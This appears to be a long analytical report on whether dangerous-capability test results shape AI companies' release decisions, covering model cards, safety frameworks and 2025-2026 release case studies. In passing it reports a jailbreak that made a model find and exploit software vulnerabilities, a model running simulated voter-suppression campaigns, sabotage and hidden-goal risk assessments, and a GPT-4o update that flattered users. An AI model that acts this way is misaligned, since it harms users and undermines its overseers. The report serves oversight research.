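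Bowen and colleagues recorded only what companies disclosed, but they also worked out what the two results together would imply for a release. If a model is dangerous without safeguards and reliably refuses with them, a company might reasonably offer it through its own servers but should not publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model), because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. A reader needs both results to judge either choice.

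The comparison most closely related to the decision uses STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) drew on advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Most of the standard's 28 criteria concern method, such as how many questions a test has and who graded the answers. A few concern interpretation. To meet these, a developer must say which results would rule a capability in or out, connect its conclusions to the evidence, say what would have proved those conclusions wrong, and state how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment.

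Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers judged each criterion independently. All three then settled any disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and invited the companies to object. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19.

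None of the three companies stated concretely what would have falsified its conclusions about its model's capabilities. This is the most important gap for understanding whether scores influence decisions. For example, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a set of virology questions, but didn't say in the model card whether a score of 75% would have changed anything.

That 59% may not have been very informative, because OpenAI's older o1 model had the same score and OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, with one correct choice per question. On the harder version, which asks for every correct choice, the test's creators found that o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, they found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on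 the other three. On the virology test, though, the experts had taken the harder version, which makes the model look better by comparison.

The researchers assessed only three reports and picked them because they were among the most detailed available, so typical reports are probably worse. All three researchers had also helped to write the standard. STREAM ends with the developer's conclusion about the model and doesn't cover what the company did next. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to disclose that as well, including its reasoning for deployment and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". Nobody in these studies checked the cards against that commitment.

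The Future of Life Institute's table also shows how each company classified its model under its own framework, which is the step between the conclusion and the action. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind classified their models. Meta and xAI described tests without classifying the results, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned no dangerous-capability tests for the models in question.

Transparency rankings are less directly tied to the decision. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A company could therefore improve its risk assessment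 grade by adding tests, even if its executives ignored the results.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models awards points for disclosure alone. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic 3 of the first 18 points, which cover training data. One of the 18 concerns the pay, location and legal protection of the people who produce that data, and a developer can earn it by disclosing that it doesn't know these details.

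*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated audit of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, most of them from ordinary capability tests. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out most decisions about the testing process because developers seldom publish them.

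Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for safety-related keywords. Of these models, 498 had a card, and 256 used a term related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. But a keyword search also counts general warnings that a model may produce harmful content, and Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections offered little more. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card said. The release decision matters more for open-weight models because a developer can't take back downloaded weights.

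### What a card cannot show

A model card's length doesn't show whether anyone consulted the test results. If executives settle the release date in March and the biology team finishes its tests in April, the card can still include 40 pages of results and do well under STREAM. A test that mattered a great deal may get little or no mention in a short card. Meta's one sentence on Llama 3.1 would be true whether the company had barely looked or had delayed the model for a month while specialists examined a worrying result.

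Model cards are also a biased sample, because companies normally publish them for models they release. If a bad score stops a release, the public will usually see neither the model nor the score. The Australian surgeons' risk scores were misleading in a similar way, because the surgeons calculated them mainly for patients they had already decided not to operate on. To measure how much scores influence decisions, a researcher would need the company's dated internal records, including those for models it held back or retrained.

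### What the frameworks promise

A framework could fill part of this gap by committing the company in advance to take a certain action if it gets a certain result. Outsiders could then at least check whether the company took that action. The table compares two versions of Anthropic's framework with the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

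| Framework | What reaching a threshold triggers | Who decides | Main discretion | Is the threshold a number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Stronger safeguards before release, and a follow-up assessment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether a model is "sufficiently far" from the threshold | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Listed protections, and a published argument about risk | The same two; also the board and a trust if the case rests largely on rivals' models | Whether a model has crossed, and whether benefits justify the risk | Partly, for automated research only |
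| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": safeguards during development too | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Whether safeguards suffice; may relax them if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | No |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Alert threshold: a response plan. Critical capability level: review of a safety argument before release | Internal governance bodies | Whether an alert means the model has reached the critical level | Alerts depend on test results; critical levels are descriptions |

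None of these frameworks makes a release depend on a score alone. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds come closest to an automatic rule, but crossing one only triggers further review. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. Hospitals use early warning scores in much the same way when a score prompts a doctor to see the patient and the doctor decides on treatment.

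xAI did adopt a numerical rule. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 made it a condition of deployment that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Outsiders could check such a rule easily, but it measures how often the finished product refuses, not what the model can do. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D for its framework in 2026, compared with a B- for Anthropic. Using a number evidently did not impress them.

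### Why Anthropic moved away from fixed thresholds

Anthropic has published the most detailed history of revisions to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The first version, in 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

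In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its staff instead had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also downgraded the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive independently to a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing. It had decided that the level of ability it first chose for this threshold did not justify the stronger safeguards.

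That revision kept the link between threshold and release. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place. But it was becoming hard to tell whether a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so that less would depend on that determination.

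Two weeks later, version 3.0 made that approach general. Anthropic now lists its own plans beside a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, and says that it can't commit to following them on its own. Its main reason is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, and preferred to specify what a developer should be able to argue convincingly.

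The argument appears in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company has to present its test results, assess each threat and the overall risk, and explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. Its experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. For the danger that a model might pursue harmful goals of its own, the August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misbehavior is low. Test scores support some of these claims, but, as in structured professional judgment, no formula combines them.

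An overall assessment may describe the danger better than a yes-or-no verdict, because the threat can be serious well before a model clearly passes a test, and a saturated test can't rule anything out. Overall judgment also did better than summed scores in the HCR-20 study. But those researchers could check the judgments against what patients later did, and they had nothing to gain from a low rating. Anthropic's executives are assessing their own product and have no record of past catastrophes to learn from.

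Critics object mainly to the loss of the commitment to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such commitments before governments had put anything lasting in their place. Anthropic's account gives the objection some support, because the company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the commitment before the commitment had put it at a disadvantage. In the company's defense, a promise it expected to break would have misled everyone who relied on it.

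Anthropic has kept narrower commitments. It will delay development or deployment as needed in two cases. The first is if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's protections are weaker. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. When its argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals already pose, the Risk Report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board.

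About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but the policy says this review will not address "substantive outcomes". This is close to the kind of audit that Michael Power described. Anthropic could pass by producing every report on time and including every test result, even if no result had ever changed a decision. Reviews of the Risk Reports go further, since the reviewers assess Anthropic's reasoning and may publish their disagreements. These reviews are compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information from the public version, or when the trust asks for one.

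### A threshold with numbers in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes numbers but still leaves much to judgment. A company meets it if its models could replace its entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five of the staff's, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. At double the rate, two years' progress happens in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the effective scale of AI training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. With the rate doubled, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times that year.

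No test of a single model can measure this, because someone has to estimate how fast the whole field would have moved otherwise. In July 2026, Anthropic had to clarify that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research but other obstacles slowed it down by as much, because overall progress would stay the same and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

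Outside experts with access to the company's data read the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had said it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible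 because the filing concerned the company's progress and the card concerned a single model. But the policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses this threshold, and both the compulsory outside review and the remaining commitments to delay apply only if Anthropic has such a model. An outsider can't tell from the wording alone whether a forecast about future models is enough to trigger them.

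## Release decisions in 2025 and 2026, case by case

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together but with different safeguards. Opus 4 had the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, which added protection against biological misuse and tighter security. Sonnet 4 kept the lighter ASL-2 safeguards. Both models had gone through the same tests at about the same time, so comparing them gives better evidence than most releases do of whether the scores affected the choice of safeguards.

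### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In one of the main tests, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had decided that the risk would stay acceptable if people with the model scored up to 2.8 times as high as the internet-only group, and that a ratio of five or more would indicate significant additional risk.

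The internet-only group averaged 25%. People with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, or 1.70 times as much, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Opus 4's result was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the danger and gave the model the stronger safeguards.

The uncertainty was much larger than the gap between 2.53 and 2.8. Anthropic reported average scores of 63% ± 13 for the group that used Opus 4 and 25% ± 13 for the internet-only group, and the ends of those ranges give ratios from 1.3 to 6.3. With the internet-only group at 25%, the ratio also could not have reached the fivefold line, because perfect plans from everyone who used Opus 4 would have scored only four times as high.

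On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the need for ASL-3 and a score above 80% as establishing it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64%, which did not rule out the need for ASL-3 either, but Anthropic kept it at ASL-2. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the models for three days thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, though both models made critical errors.

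One internal team summarized the evidence, a second team criticized the summary, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. They could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though they did not conclude that it had. The version of the policy then in force required the stronger safeguards in that case.

Lower scores probably would have changed this outcome, since Sonnet 4 scored lower on the same tests and the same executives gave it lighter safeguards. But no single score determined the decision, and people who had used both models for weeks might have drawn the same distinction without any tests.

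Two months later, OpenAI made a similar choice about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out long tasks. It classified the model as High for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI called this classification precautionary, acknowledging in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the framework's definition of High. The framework required stronger safeguards only because OpenAI's leadership had chosen that classification. A slightly lower score would probably have made no difference, since the company was already acting without proof. OpenAI used much the same reasoning about cyberattacks when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

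### The staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6

That same month, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but could no longer rule this out with its tests. One task measured how much a model could speed up a program. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set of tools. The task's threshold was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

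Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five employees initially chose an answer above the lowest. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

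METR examined this evidence in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's February report. Its most serious objection to the survey was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have chosen that answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

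The follow-up made the survey even less informative. Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk, so corrections could only lower the apparent risk. If some of the other 11 had misunderstood the question and understated the risk, nobody would have found out. METR also thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

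Anthropic's summary of the result was also inaccurate, because one of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". According to METR, 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up, and one did not say. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The wording may have influenced the answers too. The survey had ASL-4, the level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, in its title, and employees read in its opening that their answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling it out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor problem, along with the small number of participants. It was more worried about whether employees can judge such capabilities at all. METR had found in its own trials that people were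 poor judges of how AI affects programmers' productivity. Some of Anthropic's employees also may not have used the new model for long.

METR also objected to the argument built on the survey, because a model that can't fully replace researchers might still speed up AI development dangerously by doing all the engineering and experiments while people choose the direction. Anthropic had assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see the reasoning.

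METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

Some of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6. The model came out in February, and METR formally began its review on March 6 and published its findings on May 8. Months of uneventful public use can reassure a reviewer, but by then the public has already taken the risk. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review, but it did not do so or remove anything.

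The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), likewise supported the release but not the process, and was alarmed that Anthropic had released the model based on a staff survey. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, he predicted that the same process would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

Higher scores on the automated tests would probably not have stopped the release, because the model had exceeded at least one of the task thresholds. The survey's influence is harder to judge. When five of the 16 employees gave worrying answers, Anthropic asked those five again. If all 16 had answered that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would presumably have had to respond.

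### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the model's system card, reports that one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its tools. These answers were at least as worrying as those in the first round for Opus 4.6. But Anthropic had since changed its policy, and the threshold now concerned whether AI was compressing two years of progress into one.

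Anthropic also measured the pace of progress by combining many benchmarks into one index of capability and comparing how fast the index rose before and after a chosen date. Depending on the date, progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast afterward. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace, so most of that range was above it.

Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it said it could trace the acceleration to advances made by human researchers rather than to AI. It added that the index reflected work done before Mythos Preview existed, that a fourfold gain in staff productivity does not make progress four times as fast, and that early reports of large contributions by AI had not held up. These objections are reasonable because the threshold is about AI's contribution, but they mean that the index alone could not have shown that Anthropic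 had reached the threshold, however fast it rose. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and that its judgments of capability increasingly relied on subjective assessment.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for a different reason. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could use the same ability, so in April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software.

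Anthropic stated in a footnote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, it assessed that catastrophic risk from novel biological and chemical weapons would have remained low even with a general release. The policy does not include cyberattacks among its core threats, which Mowshowitz (2026) called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Readers disagreed about the footnote. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one reader took it to mean that the policy had failed to control the release of a dangerous model. Another found that too pessimistic and thought Anthropic was only explaining that the specific danger was outside the policy's scope. Both readings fit the text, and under either one, the policy would have allowed a general release, but people at Anthropic decided against it.

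Test results very probably changed this decision. If the model had been no better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic would have had little reason to turn away most of its customers. It later released Claude Opus 4.8 for general use, describing it as substantially behind Mythos Preview on cyber capabilities. Cost might also have been a factor, since Mythos Preview was more than twice as expensive as the models that replaced it. But the findings were about real software and were clearly serious even without a cut-off.

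Early signs of the model's ability also worried Anthropic's staff enough that they spent 24 hours reviewing its behavior before allowing widespread internal use, which began on February 24. It was the company's first such review. A model with access to its developer's own systems could do damage weeks before any customer sees it, so a release date can be a poor guide to when a risk begins.

### Claude Fable 5

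On June 9, 2026, two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a slightly more capable model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards, was for vetted organizations.

Dangerous-capability scores had risen, so they can't explain the change, but the safeguards had improved. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the safeguards for rewards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in brief testing. Anthropic released the model anyway, saying that perfect resistance is probably impossible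 and that it aimed to make such techniques slow and expensive to develop.

The evidence on biology was close to the threshold at which a model could substitute for the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. In the test that most concerned Anthropic, six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs did better than all the specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

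Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it rarely produced original ideas and often continued with flawed plans. Anthropic called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Since the model was officially below the threshold, the policy did not require extra safeguards, but Anthropic added them anyway and routed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

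One reason Anthropic gave for the safeguards was the model's success at predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble correctly, which is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. This is unusually direct evidence that a test result influenced a safeguard. If the model had done clearly worse, the safeguards might have been narrower, although Anthropic was also worried about well-resourced attackers and wanted to release the model quickly, even if the safeguards were too broad.

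When Anthropic later repeated the crop-disease exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, specialist teams scored slightly higher than generalists, though graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. Anthropic kept the broader biology safeguards on the public version of that model, but it had applied weaker ones to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Safeguards therefore varied with the company's overall view of a model, and one somewhat more reassuring result did not lead it to remove them.

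On June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

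The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, attackers could get the same help from other models.

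Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government did not publish a rival analysis. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that recalling models over such narrow failures would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Neither the suspension nor the return was based on a capability score or company threshold.

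Anthropic responded by proposing a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate each one by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. This fits well with Theodore Porter's account of why officials adopt numbers. Outsiders had stopped trusting the company's judgment, and a shared scale might have let it show that the problem was minor. The scale would also give the government a clearer basis for acting against a serious problem.

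### A score in the danger range

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, after the August Risk Report had expressed less confidence than earlier reports. One of the new results was in the range of Tier 2, a threshold for harmful manipulation in the separate framework that Anthropic uses to comply with Californian and European law. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships with its targets, and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

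The test put a version of the model without safeguards in charge of fake accounts on simulated social media. Its task in one scenario was to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it was to inflame social divisions. The model attempted each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels. These scores are the medians at the hardest level.

| Model, without safeguards | Discouraging voters (out of 32) | Inflaming divisions (out of 32) |
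|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test was saturated and its targets were simulated. Saturation is only a partly convincing reason, since the test still clearly separated the new model from the older ones, even if it could not have measured a much better performance. The simulated targets are a stronger reason, because the definition of Tier 2 depends on effects on real people, and a simulated voter may be far easier to fool than a real one.

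But that reason would apply to any score on this test, even a perfect 32, so no result could have shown that the model had reached Tier 2. Anthropic noted that the finished models refused these tasks and that it was continuing to improve its safeguards while it developed a more realistic test. A trial with consenting human participants and harmless topics might be more conclusive.

Anthropic made other judgments about this release without scores. It did not run its automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models had exceeded the best human results on many of them and the scores no longer played a significant part in its decisions. It relied mainly on staff experience of working with the model. It also said it may skip expensive human trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This is consistent with Pauker and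 Kassirer's reasoning that doctors should not order a test that can't affect treatment. However, outsiders lose a series of results they could have compared across models.

In one case, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by a model pursuing its own harmful aims from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents were not part of the planned tests, and Anthropic still released the new models after raising the estimate.

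Anthropic relied on the same kind of overall judgment in November when it announced, days after METR reviewed the company's August report, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The announcement concerned a trend, so a somewhat higher or lower test score for Claude Mythos 5.2 probably would not have changed it.

### Good metrics and uneasy testers

In all of these cases except the government's order, a company's judgment overrode its scores or filled a gap in them. In April 2025, OpenAI instead let scores override its judgment when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Those scores measured quality and popularity rather than dangerous capabilities.

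The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who try out each model before release, felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, so the testers had no results to counter the good scores. The company released the update on April 25.

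Users soon found that the model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It later wrote that siding with the positive results had been the wrong call. It suspected that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery. If so, the user trials could not have revealed the problem, because they also measured user approval.

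OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block future launches over concerns about behavior, even when the metrics looked good. A different score would very probably have changed the decision to release the update. OpenAI would have had little reason to go ahead if users in the trials had disliked the update, or if a sycophancy test had existed and the model had failed it.

Like a nurse who is worried about a patient with a normal early warning score, the testers sensed something that the formal measures left out. This one case does not show that testers' unease is usually justified, because OpenAI would have had no reason to publish an account of any earlier updates that made testers uneasy but turned out well.

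### Time to test and time to publish

Safety scores can influence a release only if they are available before the decision. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months for earlier models. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months in. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

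Both accounts could be true. Automated question sets take hours, and a company can run them repeatedly during training. Experts looking for an unexpected danger need longer. According to *Section 2*, METR and the research group Epoch AI had so little time with Mythos Preview that their results were only a lower limit on its ability. A developer can still treat a high result from such a test as a warning, but a low one gives little reassurance.

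Some developers have published their results late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model's safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. Executives may have seen the results well before the public did, so a late card doesn't prove that the tests were late. But outsiders can't check, and a company that publishes after release can choose its explanation once it knows how the release went.

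Anthropic's timing has also drawn criticism. Its policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. For some internal models, it had to publish within 30 days of determining that they posed significant additional risks. It published the discussion of Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, 42 days after widespread internal use began. By then, some outside partners had been using the model for several weeks.

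*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably broke the first rule, because giving the model to outside partners should count as public deployment. It is less clear whether the company broke the second. The policy did not define public deployment, specify how soon Anthropic had to determine whether an internal model was covered, or explain how large a "significant" risk was. The delay may have mattered little for safety, as the critic acknowledges, but it matters more as a sign of whether the company can follow its own policy.

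Outsiders can't assess whether safety scores influenced the release decisions for the Meta, xAI and Chinese models in the Future of Life Institute's table, because the companies either didn't classify their results or mentioned no dangerous-capability tests. Google DeepMind reviewed Gemini 2.5 Pro after the model crossed an alert threshold, but outsiders can't tell how close the reviewers came to a different conclusion.

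### Decisions that nobody sees

| Release | What the tests showed | Decision, and who made it | Did the framework require it? | Would a different score have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good metrics; some testers uneasy | Released, then withdrawn; OpenAI | No dangerous-capability threshold involved | Very probably |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Below one line, above another | Stronger safeguards; chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, once they could not rule out the danger | Probably, if clearly lower |
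| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence of High capability | Stronger safeguards; OpenAI leadership, with internal advisers | Yes, once OpenAI chose to classify it as High | Probably only if much lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Research tests saturated; staff survey below 50% | Released under existing safeguards; chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Allowed, if the judgment was right | Test scores: probably not. Survey: perhaps |
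| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A leap in hacking ability | Selected partners only; Anthropic, individuals not named | No | Very probably |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Near a biological threshold; strong hacking ability | General release with new safeguards; Responsible Scaling Officer assessed the risk | Not the extra biology safeguards | Probably the breadth of the safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Manipulation score in the Tier 2 range | Released; result classed as inconclusive by Anthropic | No, because Anthropic did not find Tier 2 reached | Not a higher score on this test |

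The last column contains estimates, based largely on companies' own explanations of decisions they had already made. Five of the seven rows concern Anthropic, mainly because it publishes the most about its reasoning. A developer that ignored its scores and published nothing would not appear in the table.

Every model in the table also reached at least some outside users. Mythos Preview comes closest to being an exception, as the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. A score that led a developer to scrap or retrain a model would have had more influence than any in the table, so the companies may rely on their scores more than these cases suggest.

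Internal disagreements are just as hard to see, and they could support the opposite conclusion. The public learned from Anthropic's own report that five employees initially gave more worrying answers about Opus 4.6, and METR's request for details revealed that one of them never directly answered again. OpenAI described its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update only after it had reached millions of people and failed.

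## What happens when a rule ties the decision to the score

Since February 27, 2002, a patient's place in line for a donated liver in the United States has depended mainly on a formula, and a doctor who thinks another patient needs the organ more can't simply reorder the list. Kentucky tied bail decisions to a risk score less strictly. In June 2011, a new policy there recommended against money bail for defendants below the high-risk level but let judges decide otherwise. Because each rule began on a known date, researchers could compare what happened before and after it.

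### Ranking patients for a liver

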